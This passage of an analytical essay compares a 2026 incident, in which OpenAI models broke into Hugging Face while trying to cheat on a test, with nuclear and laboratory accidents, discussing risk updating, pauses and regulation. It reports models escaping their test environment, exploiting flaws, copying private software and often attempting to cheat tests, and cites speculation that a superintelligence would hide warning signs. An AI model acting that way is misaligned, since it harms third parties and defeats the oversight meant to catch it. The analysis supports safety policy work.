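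Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argued on 29 July that OpenAI's description of the accident had turned an admission of poor control into an advertisement for its models' power. Klonick thought people who accepted that description would demand the wrong remedies, such as a kill switch, which is meant for a machine that is too powerful. Klonick saw an ordinary company that had turned off its safeguards and exposed someone else to harm. The better remedies, in Klonick's view, would be compulsory incident reports, independent audits of test environments, security standards for internal testing, and liability for damage to others.

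Klonick was right about much of this. OpenAI's August investigation found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, had it been running then. But Klonick's claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had found flaws that neither the company nor the software's maker knew about, and OpenAI's training had encouraged them to look for flaws, which better security would not have changed.

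Klonick makes none of the five accident arguments. The nearest thing to a laboratory comparison comes from Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, whom Klonick describes as likening advanced AI models to biological weapons while calling for a ban on superintelligence. Klonick's own proposals are closer to the inspections and incident reporting that followed Three Mile Island. Those measures did not require anyone to decide whether the reactor or its operators were more to blame.

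## What one accident shows about the risk

A single accident proves that a kind of failure is possible. How much it should raise someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they knew beforehand. Three Mile Island is a good example because less than four years earlier the American government had published an estimate of how often reactors would melt down.

The estimate appeared in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, took three years to prepare. American reactors of the types they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none had melted any fuel, so the team had no past meltdowns on which to base an estimate. Instead, they traced thousands of ways pumps, valves and operators could fail in combination, estimated how likely each one was, and added up the results. They concluded that a core would melt about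 once in 20,000 reactor-years.

By March 1979 American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years, according to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*. The 1975 study's estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. If that was right, the expected number by then was 400 divided by 20,000, or 0.02. For rare, independent accidents, the chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2 percent. (If the true count was nearer 500 reactor-years, the chance was about 2.5 percent.) Rasmussen's team also allowed that their probabilities might be five times too low, which would raise the 2 percent to nearly 10 percent.

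The same evaluation found the accident consistent with the 1975 estimate. That is fair, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen, but the accident was also consistent with much higher rates.

### Updating an estimate after one accident

Engineers have a standard way to combine an earlier belief about an accident rate with new evidence. They describe the belief with a gamma distribution, a curve over all the possible rates, which has two parameters: a shape, *a*, and a rate, *b*. The best estimate of the accident rate is *a*/*b*. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the new estimate is

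(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *T*)

People with this belief reason as if they had already seen *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, and then add the real figures to these. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) derives the formula for financial losses, and the NRC teaches it to reactor risk analysts. In one NRC exercise, a plant has about a 3.6 percent chance of losing its outside power supply in any year, based on the industry's record. One such loss in 9.2 years raises the estimate for that plant to 4.9 percent, a modest change because the industry already knew a lot about power cuts.

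Applied to Three Mile Island, the formula gives very different results for three people who all started with the same estimate of 1 in 20,000:

| Belief before the accident | *a* | *b* | Estimate after one melt in 400 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 10 | 200,000 | 1 in 18,200 |
| Fairly confident | 1 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,200 |
| Very unsure | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

One accident changes an estimate of risk most when people understood the risk least beforehand. The fairly confident person's estimate about doubles, from 0.00005 to 0.000098 per reactor-year, while the very unsure person's rises about ninefold, to 0.00046. The very unsure person had thought the true rate was probably close to zero but might be very high, and the accident made the rates close to zero hard to believe.

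According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, a review committee had called some of the study's calculations "indefensible", and the NRC had disowned its executive summary two months before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident then restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had correctly identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns. But it also made the team's estimated accident rate harder to believe. Regulators could use the findings about causes immediately, but they could not improve the estimate of the rate until more accidents had happened.

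### The record since 1979

Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) counted eight commercial reactors whose cores had fully or partly melted in 15,247 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Counting the three reactors at Fukushima as one accident lowers the rate to one per 2,500. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one per 3,704 and found that reactor operators had learned little or nothing from earlier accidents, depending on the list of accidents used. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts in more than 19,000 reactor-years, again about one per 1,900, but argues that the real risk is significantly lower.

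These rates are roughly five to ten times the 1975 estimate, and close to what the very unsure person would have concluded from Three Mile Island alone. But the match is partly luck, because the worldwide record includes Soviet and French designs that Rasmussen's team did not study. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without a second core melt. That record lowers the very unsure person's estimate to about 1 in 6,400 and the fairly confident person's to 1 in 12,500. One accident can raise an estimate too much, and it may take decades of experience to correct it.

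The formula also assumes that accidents are independent and that their rate is constant. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, reject the assumption of independence. Their method, which gives recent events more weight, implies that Fukushima made a meltdown somewhere in the world ten times as likely in the following year. Adding Fukushima to Raju's list would raise the rate by only 20 to 60 percent, depending on whether it counts as one accident or three. Which estimate is better depends on how relevant the accidents of the 1970s and 1980s still are to today's reactors.

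Anyone who claims to be very confident that the rate is low needs to justify it. Manufacturers of newer reactors have calculated rates between about 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 10 million, but Raju shows that the record of accidents would be almost impossible if rates had really been that low. Most operating experience comes from older designs, so this is a better test of the manufacturers' method than of their reactors. The method can seriously underestimate the chance of many parts failing together. Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The NRC later warned that calculated rates below 1 in 100,000 "should be viewed with caution".

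AI has no settled equivalent of the reactor-year. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one per 47,000, but next year's models will differ from the ones in those runs. It is also unclear which AI systems an accident is evidence about. Soon after the July incident, Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, warned against concluding that current methods of training models to behave well had failed. He suspected that some of the models involved had never had such training.

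Before July 2026, people had so little evidence about AI escapes that most of their beliefs probably resembled the bottom row of the table. Anyone who had believed, without much evidence, that an escape was very unlikely should have changed their mind a good deal.

### How often and how bad

The calculation so far covers only how often cores melt. Rasmussen's team defined risk by both likelihood and consequences, and thought the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant. They estimated that an accident causing ten or more early deaths would happen about once in 3 million reactor-years, or in about one of every 150 core melts. They gave their worst case, 3,300 early deaths, a chance of about one in a billion.

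Three Mile Island, seven years before Chernobyl, looked like the typical core melt in the study, but a mild first melt would have been likely even if the team had badly underestimated how often melts are severe. If one melt in five were severe, the first would still be mild 80 percent of the time. Someone who considered rates of one in five and one in 150 equally likely should, after a single mild melt, shift only to about 45 percent for the first and 55 percent for the second.

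*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that accidents became less frequent over the decades, though any further decline after Chernobyl was not statistically significant. After 1979, however, the damage became heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme accidents could outweigh all the others. How often accidents happen and how much harm they do are therefore separate questions, and in such an industry even a long list of small accidents is a poor guide to the total harm to expect.

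### Cowen and Alexander on a harmless incident

The economist Tyler Cowen applied this kind of reasoning to the July 2026 incident in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). Cowen listed three ways in which it might change someone's mind:

- It happened sooner and more dramatically than Cowen expected, which is a reason to worry more.
- The "inferior Chinese cyber-defense" seemed to work well, which is a reason to worry less.
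- As far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed, which is also a reason to worry less.

Cowen called the net effect "indeterminate", but complained that few people were paying attention to the two reassuring points.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He said that Cowen had believed Hugging Face's publicity, and that the Chinese model had only analysed records of the attack afterwards and had not identified the attacker. This seems mostly right. Hugging Face's staff did stop the attack, but not before the agents had copied private software.

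Alexander thought the third point was worse, and offered three comparisons. A patient whose first symptom of cancer is a slight cough should not conclude that the cancer is mild. If the first bomb at Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a ship, people can't infer from it how bad the rest of the raid will be, and they can't judge the centre of a hurricane by light rain at its edge. Cancers and hurricanes get worse as they go on, while an air raid has many chances to do harm. Alexander thought people already know roughly how much damage hacking can do and that AI keeps improving, so they need not rely on one lucky example.

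Cowen is right that a harmless outcome is some evidence of lower risk. If the agents had shut down a hospital, everyone would have taken that as a reason to worry more, so the fact that they didn't is a reason to worry less. But it is very weak evidence, for the same reason that one mild meltdown was. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus took some comfort from the models' limited aim of cheating on a test, but still expected more incidents of this type.

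Alexander's comparisons work better for hacking than for the larger dangers. Doctors know that cancer tends to spread because they have seen millions of cases. Nobody has seen how AI accidents develop as models improve, so a skeptic could fairly say that the hurricane comparison assumes they will become catastrophic. Alexander's case is stronger than the skeptic's on the narrower claim that later break-ins could do serious damage.

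The two also began with different expectations. Alexander said he found it hard to understand people who had changed their minds because of the incident, since he had expected something like it. Sam Altman described it as the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In terms of the formula, Alexander began with a high estimate and was confident in it, so one more example changed it little.

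### Near misses

An accident is seldom the first signal, as Davis-Besse and the early warnings inside OpenAI showed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026, tries to explain why organisations let such signals pass. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. "Normalization of deviance" means that a practice that breaks safety rules comes to seem normal because it keeps not causing a disaster. The paper names four causes:

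- Pressure to produce makes anyone who wants to stop prove that the danger is real.
- People treat past success as proof of safety.
- Divided responsibilities keep information from those who could act on it.
- Regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The paper compares this with AI companies, which write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

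The paper calls it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, because a safe flight is weak evidence of safety. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 had a 38 percent chance of all returning safely. The managers' worse mistake was to find the damaged seals reassuring because the shuttle had survived. People who take comfort from the harmless end of the July incident risk making the same mistake, since the agents got past several barriers before the attack ended.

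The paper acknowledges that it cannot show how often this sort of drift leads to disaster, because the three cases it selected were all thoroughly investigated failures. Many organisations may take the same shortcuts for decades without an accident. Signs of drift at an AI company are therefore a reason to investigate, but they aren't enough to estimate the probability of an accident.

Counting near misses can provide an estimate of the risk. Suppose inspectors had recorded eight relief valves sticking open in 400 reactor-years, and judged that one such failure in ten would melt the core. Before any core had melted, they would have expected 0.8 melts in that time, or 1 in 500 reactor-years. The "one in ten" is still a judgement, but engineers can test it on a simulator, which is much easier than testing a claim of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years.

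This works only if people report near misses. Ortega (2025) writes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that American rules for nuclear power, aviation and some biological research already require reports of certain near misses or early signs of harm. Ortega proposes that AI companies first set out their reasons for thinking a model safe, then tell the government within 24 hours about any event that weakens those reasons. The proposal covers only publicly released models, and an unreleased model did most of the damage in July, but Ortega says the same approach could in principle cover models in internal use. *linkpost thoughts on the recent openai hack*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it was lucky anyone discovered the incident, partly because Hugging Face went public. If so, other incidents may have gone unnoticed.

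### Accidents that allow no second attempt

After every accident in the nuclear and laboratory cases, enough people and institutions survived to investigate it and change the rules. Some people fear an AI accident after which nobody could. Their argument against waiting for accidents to reveal the risk goes roughly like this:

- P1: People can learn from an accident only if they are still able to change course afterwards.
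- P2: The worst AI accident might leave them unable to.
- P3: Smaller accidents may not come first, or may not teach people how to prevent the worst one.
- Conclusion: It is unsafe to wait for an accident to show how dangerous AI is.

Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable accident is 1 percent in each period, which could be a year or a new generation of models. The chance of getting through 50 periods is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent, so 50 periods without an accident would not show that the risk was small. The formula for reactors is little help here either, because anyone still able to use it will have counted zero past accidents. Each period without an accident lowers the estimate a little, so the estimate would be lowest just before the accident.

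P3 is the most doubtful premise. The July incident was a smaller accident that came first, and OpenAI did learn from it. Alexander expects weaker AI systems to give people a few more chances to learn this way, but thinks a superintelligent system would understand the effect of warning shots and try to avoid giving any. If he is right, a run of small, well-handled incidents would be poor evidence about the systems that matter most.

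The 1 percent is a guess, because nobody has a record from which to calculate it, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. At 0.01 percent per period, the chance of getting through 50 periods is 99.5 percent, and at 5 percent it is only about 8 percent. Early reactor estimates were guesses too. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that in 1957 the American government polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Not knowing the figure is no reason to assume the risk is small, and someone who rejects 1 percent because it is a guess has no better grounds for 0.01 percent.

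Another reply is that stopping has its own risks. Alexander, who wants a coordinated slowdown, thinks removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 percent. Its staff and computing power would probably move to competitors, which might speed up the leader. If the most careful company stopped, it would also lose its influence.

Suppose a pause halves the 1 percent risk for ten periods. If the risk then returns to 1 percent, the chance of getting through all 50 periods rises from 61 to 64 percent. If the pause instead lets a careless developer take the lead, and the risk is 1.5 percent afterward, the chance falls to 52 percent. If people use the pause to find methods that keep the risk at half a percent, the chance rises to 78 percent. In this example, most of the benefit or harm of a pause comes after it ends.

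## How the cases compare with each other and with AI

After these accidents, governments, companies and scientists stopped work for anything from a few days to several decades. For each case, the table shows what stopped, who decided, how long the stop lasted, what had to happen before work resumed, and what people stood to lose by stopping or by continuing.

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Condition for restarting | Loss from stopping / risk of continuing |
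|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | Cutter's vaccine, then all polio vaccination | Surgeon general | Under a week nationally | Plant inspections, then stricter tests | Delayed vaccination / live virus in some batches |
| Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978 | Smallpox work at most laboratories | Governments and laboratories, urged by WHO | Mostly permanent | Secure new buildings at two centres | Very little / another escape |
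| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Nothing known | Soviet military | – | None known | – / further leaks |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Undamaged Unit 1; new licences | NRC | Six years for Unit 1; about a year for licences | New safety criteria; an owner fit to run the plant | Lost electricity / another meltdown |
| Chernobyl, 1986: the plant | Three undamaged reactors | Soviet state | 5 to 20 months | Decontamination and modifications | Lost electricity / another explosion |
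| Chernobyl, 1986: Italy | All reactors | Government, after a referendum | Permanent so far | None | More imported power / an Italian accident |
| SARS, Pirbright and Lanzhou, 2003–2019 | The site or product responsible | Mostly national authorities | Mostly temporary | Varied by site | Local research or production / another leak |
| Japan after Fukushima, 2011 | Every reactor | Owners and local leaders, later the NRA | Usually four years or more; some permanent | NRA approval and local consent | Perhaps 4,500 deaths by 2014 / a one in eight chance of another accident |
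| Germany, 2011 | Eight reactors at once, nine more by 2023 | Parliament | Permanent | None | €3–8 billion a year / a rare but very costly accident |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | Work to make H5N1 spread more easily | 39 researchers | One year | Vague | Delayed research / an escape of disputed likelihood |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | Federal money for some flu, SARS and MERS experiments | US government | Three years | A new review procedure | Delayed research / the same disputed risk |
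| Virus research funding, 2025–2026 | Federal money for a wider range of experiments | President and White House | Since May 2025 | Outside review for some work, none for banned work | Lost grants / the same disputed risk |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Some training and testing | The companies | Two weeks or more | Their own security requirements | Cost and delay / another break-in |

### What made some stops long

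Five factors might explain why some stops lasted so much longer than others, but each has cases that count against it.

Greater harm led to a longer shutdown in some cases but not in others. Fukushima drove 160,000 people from their homes, and most of Japan's reactors stayed off for years. The break-in of July 2026 injured nobody, and OpenAI's main pause lasted two weeks. But Chernobyl did more harm than Fukushima, and its undamaged reactors were running again within 20 months. Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, yet the undamaged reactor there stayed shut for six years.

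Earlier opposition helps explain Germany's response, since people there had protested against reactors since the 1970s. France had significant protests too, but they achieved much less than protests elsewhere, according to AI Impacts' *Nuclear power*. The French government had announced its main building programme without debate in parliament. Opponents probably need some access to government before an accident can help them much, and the German Greens had already been in government.

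People also give up a technology more readily if they have a substitute. Italy got only a few percent of its electricity from reactors, and doctors no longer needed new treatments for smallpox. Lithuania is a clear exception, since it closed the plant that supplied most of its power. Japan is a partial one, because it could replace its reactors by importing fuel, but at a high price.

The number of operators seems to matter mainly when a stop is voluntary, because then each of them has to agree. Smallpox research and the flu moratorium of 2012 fit the expectation that fewer operators make a stop easier to arrange. But the NRC paused licensing for dozens of American power companies at once, and the single operator at Sverdlovsk apparently never stopped.

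The NRC could keep Unit 1 at Three Mile Island shut, and Japan's regulator could refuse to let Tsuruga 2 restart, because both had the power to license reactors. Licensing power doesn't explain every shutdown. Germany's parliament closed reactors that a panel of technical experts had found fairly robust, and Japanese governors kept reactors off for years without any legal veto.

A sixth factor, whether the people who could allow a restart would suffer if the work stayed stopped, fits more of the cases. The Soviet state needed Chernobyl's electricity, and American officials in 1955 faced a polio season without a vaccine. Both restarted quickly. China froze all new nuclear projects after Fukushima, according to UNIDIR's *World nuclear industry renaissance or decline* (2012), but it needed the power and soon resumed building. By contrast, the NRC sells no electricity, a Japanese governor pays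 little of the national fuel bill, and the European Union lost almost nothing when Lithuania closed its plant.

This pattern has exceptions too. German and Italian voters supported closures that would raise their own bills, and the flu researchers extended their own pause from 60 days to a year. But if the pattern holds, AI companies that decide for themselves when to resume will usually take short pauses, because they lose the most from long ones.

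### Too few cases, and who picks them

Anyone can find a pattern like this after looking at the cases, so the same cases can't confirm it. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and the table's 13 rows cover fewer than half of them.

Hatz collects similar warnings from the literature on nuclear analogies for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can observe the 1980s without Three Mile Island. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of atomic energy, warn against reasoning from a single example and about bias in the historical record. Sverdlovsk is an extreme example of this bias, since the official record was false for 13 years.

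Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it would probably have excluded a paper concluding that nuclear history holds no lessons for AI. That makes it less surprising that the review found the comparison useful.

The conclusion of an argument can depend on which case is chosen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people turned down despite strong reasons to want them. It treats nuclear power in Italy as an example, but says that nuclear power in France is definitely not one. A writer could therefore cite Italy as evidence that countries can give up a powerful technology, or France as evidence that they can't. People also remember accidents that had political consequences better than those that had none, such as the fire at Browns Ferry. A list of famous accidents therefore makes strong political reactions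 look more common than they are.

### Where the 72 and 90 percent figures come from

Statistical studies can include many countries but only a few major accidents. CNAS relied on such studies in March 2025 when it associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. It also said that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

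Both figures probably come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. In *Splitting Atoms* (2011), he studied 123 countries between 1965 and 2000 and found that major accidents substantially reduced the probability of their building nuclear power plants. According to *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann, 2011), the data included the date and location of every nuclear power plant in the International Atomic Energy Agency's records, and nearly 75 accidents. They also included each country's wealth, energy security and capacity to produce energy, so that he could account for other reasons to build.

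Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a country built a plant. The model included a separate variable for each of the two accidents, and both had a significant negative effect.

A lower chance that a country builds reactors is different from a decline in the number built. If a country goes from starting six reactors in a year to starting one, a yes-or-no measure of whether it built shows no change. A 90 percent reduction in a 10 percent chance of building in a given year leaves a 1 percent chance. CNAS's wording for Chernobyl fits a model of the chance that a country builds, but its wording for Three Mile Island may not.

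A larger problem is that a marker for the years after an accident also picks up the effects of anything else that changed around that time. Global construction starts peaked at 44 in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island, according to BMK's *No signs nuclear renaissance*. Koomey's *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* points out that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) dates the turn in American regulation and politics to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Controlling for a country's wealth and energy needs would not remove the effect of stricter rules or of a backlog of reactors already on order.

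### Other studies of construction

*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reached a different result for Three Mile Island. The study measured how much reactor capacity each of 31 countries began building every year from 1965 to 2009. After allowing for energy use and the previous year's construction, Csereklyei found that Three Mile Island had a large effect in the United States but none worldwide. Chernobyl had a worldwide effect, which lasted until at least 2009 in several countries.

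The size of the Chernobyl effect is hard to interpret. Csereklyei used logarithms of capacity, got a coefficient of −0.82, and took this to mean that new construction would have been 82 percent higher without the accident. The usual conversion is e^(−0.82) = 0.44, a fall of 56 percent. A version that allows for a general downward trend gives −0.54, or a fall of 42 percent.

Even these percentages are uncertain, because in more than half of the observations a country started no reactors. Zero has no logarithm, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, going from no reactors to one 1,000-megawatt reactor is an increase of 6.9. A coefficient of −0.82 could therefore mean that in a typical year about one country in eight started nothing when it would otherwise have started one such reactor.

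Csereklyei also tried 30,504 combinations of how long the effects of three accidents might have lasted in each country, kept the one that fitted best, and tested it on the same data. This makes the effects look more certain than they are. The method also gave some odd results, such as a decades-long effect on China from a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland, which Csereklyei calls highly questionable. The study left out most plants that companies abandoned after Three Mile Island, which could hide some of that accident's effect.

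*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) examines the narrower question of why some of 79 countries connected a first large reactor between 1950 and 2018 while others did not. Accidents played only a minor role. The size of the economy, growth in electricity demand, dependence on imported energy and closeness to a major supplier explained much more. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors had both fast-growing demand and the means to build one. The minor role of accidents conflicts with Fuhrmann's finding that they had an especially strong effect on countries that had not yet invested in nuclear power.

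*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that after Chernobyl, growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, and by more in democracies. But reactors take years to build, so one due to open in 1987 would have been under construction well before the accident. Part of the sudden drop probably happened because orders dried up in the 1970s.

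The evidence on politics is more useful for thinking about AI. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, especially when the vote was close. Donations are not random, so this doesn't prove that the money changed votes, but it suggests that an accident can help people who already have their own reasons to oppose a technology.

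The studies suggest that a very severe accident slows new reactor construction, and that a smaller one does so mainly in the country where it happens. None of them justifies using 72 percent as a forecast for AI. They also measure whether reactors are built or opened, which is closer to training new models than to using existing ones. A country could stop ordering reactors and still run its old ones for decades, as the United States did.

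### Who decided that work could resume

Reactor owners in Japan and the United States had to satisfy a regulator that could refuse before they could restart their reactors. In 1955 the vaccine companies had to do the same before releasing each batch. Virus research had a weaker check under the P3CO framework, which let the funding agencies decide which projects to refer for review. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own conditions and judged themselves whether they had met them, much as the Soviet state had done at Chernobyl.

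A company can sometimes hold itself to its own safety conditions. In early October, OpenAI shelved the launch of a newer version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a competitor had been about to overtake it, and nothing prevents the company from changing the tests.

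An outside judge, by contrast, can be too slow. Among Japan's restarted reactors, the median wait between applying to the regulator and returning to commercial operation was about five years, long enough for companies to release and replace several generations of AI models. A regulator for AI would need a deadline, like the 90 days that the American policy of 2026 gives reviewers of risky virus research, and enough staff to meet it. Otherwise companies would press it to approve models it had not examined properly.

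### Running AI companies like nuclear plants

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, argued in an October essay for The Atlantic that AI companies should copy nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted enough layers of protection that a single human mistake could not lead to disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to work this way, "but other people do". OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

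Early American nuclear regulators had no accidents to learn from, so they imagined the worst thing that might realistically happen to a reactor and asked designers to prove that their plants would stay safe, according to a *Book Review* of the history *Safe Enough?*. AI developers could do the same before each large training run. But the method only works if the imagined accident is bad enough. Csereklyei notes that the tsunami defences at Fukushima allowed for a wave of 5.7 metres, and the actual wave was 14 metres high.

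Robinson's proposal is mainly about how a company behaves. Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article for Live Science published three weeks later, is about how companies deal with one another. The argument goes roughly like this:

- P1: AI companies are hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow, and one disaster could discredit them all.
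- P2: Nuclear companies had a similar problem and managed to regulate themselves.
- Conclusion: AI companies should start regulating themselves now, before an accident costs them their credibility and brings legal consequences.

Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential. P1 is plausible, and it resembles the reason American power companies set up INPO, their inspection body. P2 needs qualifying, because a government regulator backed INPO. Most American power companies in 1979 also sold electricity in separate territories, so they gained nothing from an accident at another company's plant. An AI company might win customers from a rival that had an accident. That gives it less reason to share what it knows about preventing accidents, though it would still suffer if the public turned against the whole industry.

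One objection to nuclear-style regulation is that it can stop a technology from developing. Makarin and colleagues write that American regulators take six or seven years to approve a plant, and that requirements added during construction cause large cost overruns. The cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from an estimated $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Wages and building experience also differ between the two countries, so regulation can't explain the whole gap.

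Freezing a technology can even make it more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies built fewer new reactors and kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that the older reactors had more accidents. An AI regulator that examined only new models could have the same effect if it kept companies on older models that behaved worse. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat in the test based on the July incident, while the newer Astra never did.

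Licensing can also protect the largest companies. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that regulation costs an average American nuclear plant around $60 million a year. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a start-up could not. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California's AI law does, though the exemption would have to end once a small company trained a dangerous model. People who want AI development to stop may not mind a freeze, but they should object to a system that stops everyone except the leading companies.

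### Differences that change the case for stopping

The works Hatz reviews list many differences between AI and nuclear technology. Five of these differences bear on whether to stop after an accident, and they don't all favour the same answer.

Copying matters most once a model is public, because anyone can then duplicate it much faster than they could a reactor, and the copies keep running if its developer shuts down. This favours stopping before publication, while one company still controls every copy. The case for stopping afterwards is weaker because a halt would remove less of the danger. The model that did most of the damage in July was unreleased, so OpenAI could still stop it.

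Experience goes out of date faster in AI than in nuclear power. Soviet engineers could fix the RBMKs because they were still running the same reactors years later, whereas an AI company may replace a model before investigators have finished studying it. A good safety record is therefore a weaker reason to continue with AI than with reactors. But because AI advances quickly, each month of delay also holds back more progress. Overall, the difference in speed favours stopping after an accident, provided that the stop is short.

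AI's wide range of uses is a reason to keep at least existing models running. A commercial reactor mainly makes electricity, whereas the same AI model may help a programmer, a hospital and a school, so switching it off would harm people in ways that nobody could fully list beforehand. This is a much weaker argument against halting a training run or a hacking test.

An AI company or country that stops alone might lose its lead to a less careful rival, which gives it a reason to continue. Italy, by contrast, could buy electricity from France when it closed its reactors, and closing them did not make it fall behind in a race. In one model that Hatz describes, even spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

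The same rivalry is a reason for everyone to stop together, if they can check on one another. Some researchers think inspectors could do this by tracking the chips used to train AI. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Until somebody shows that such checks work, rivalry remains one of the better arguments against a long halt by a single country.

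The difference that most favours stopping is the uncertainty about AI's worst case, because the worst accident might leave nobody able to learn from it. This is a stronger reason to halt work that might lead to such an accident, such as training much more capable models, than to halt AI in general.

Uncertainty also makes a joint halt harder to negotiate. After 1945 every government knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but according to several works in Hatz's review, there is no comparable agreement about the harm AI could do. People who expect the worst AI accident to be an expensive cyberattack can reasonably weigh that risk against the benefits of continuing, as economists did with German reactors, while people who think an accident could kill everyone will want much stronger evidence of safety before work resumes.
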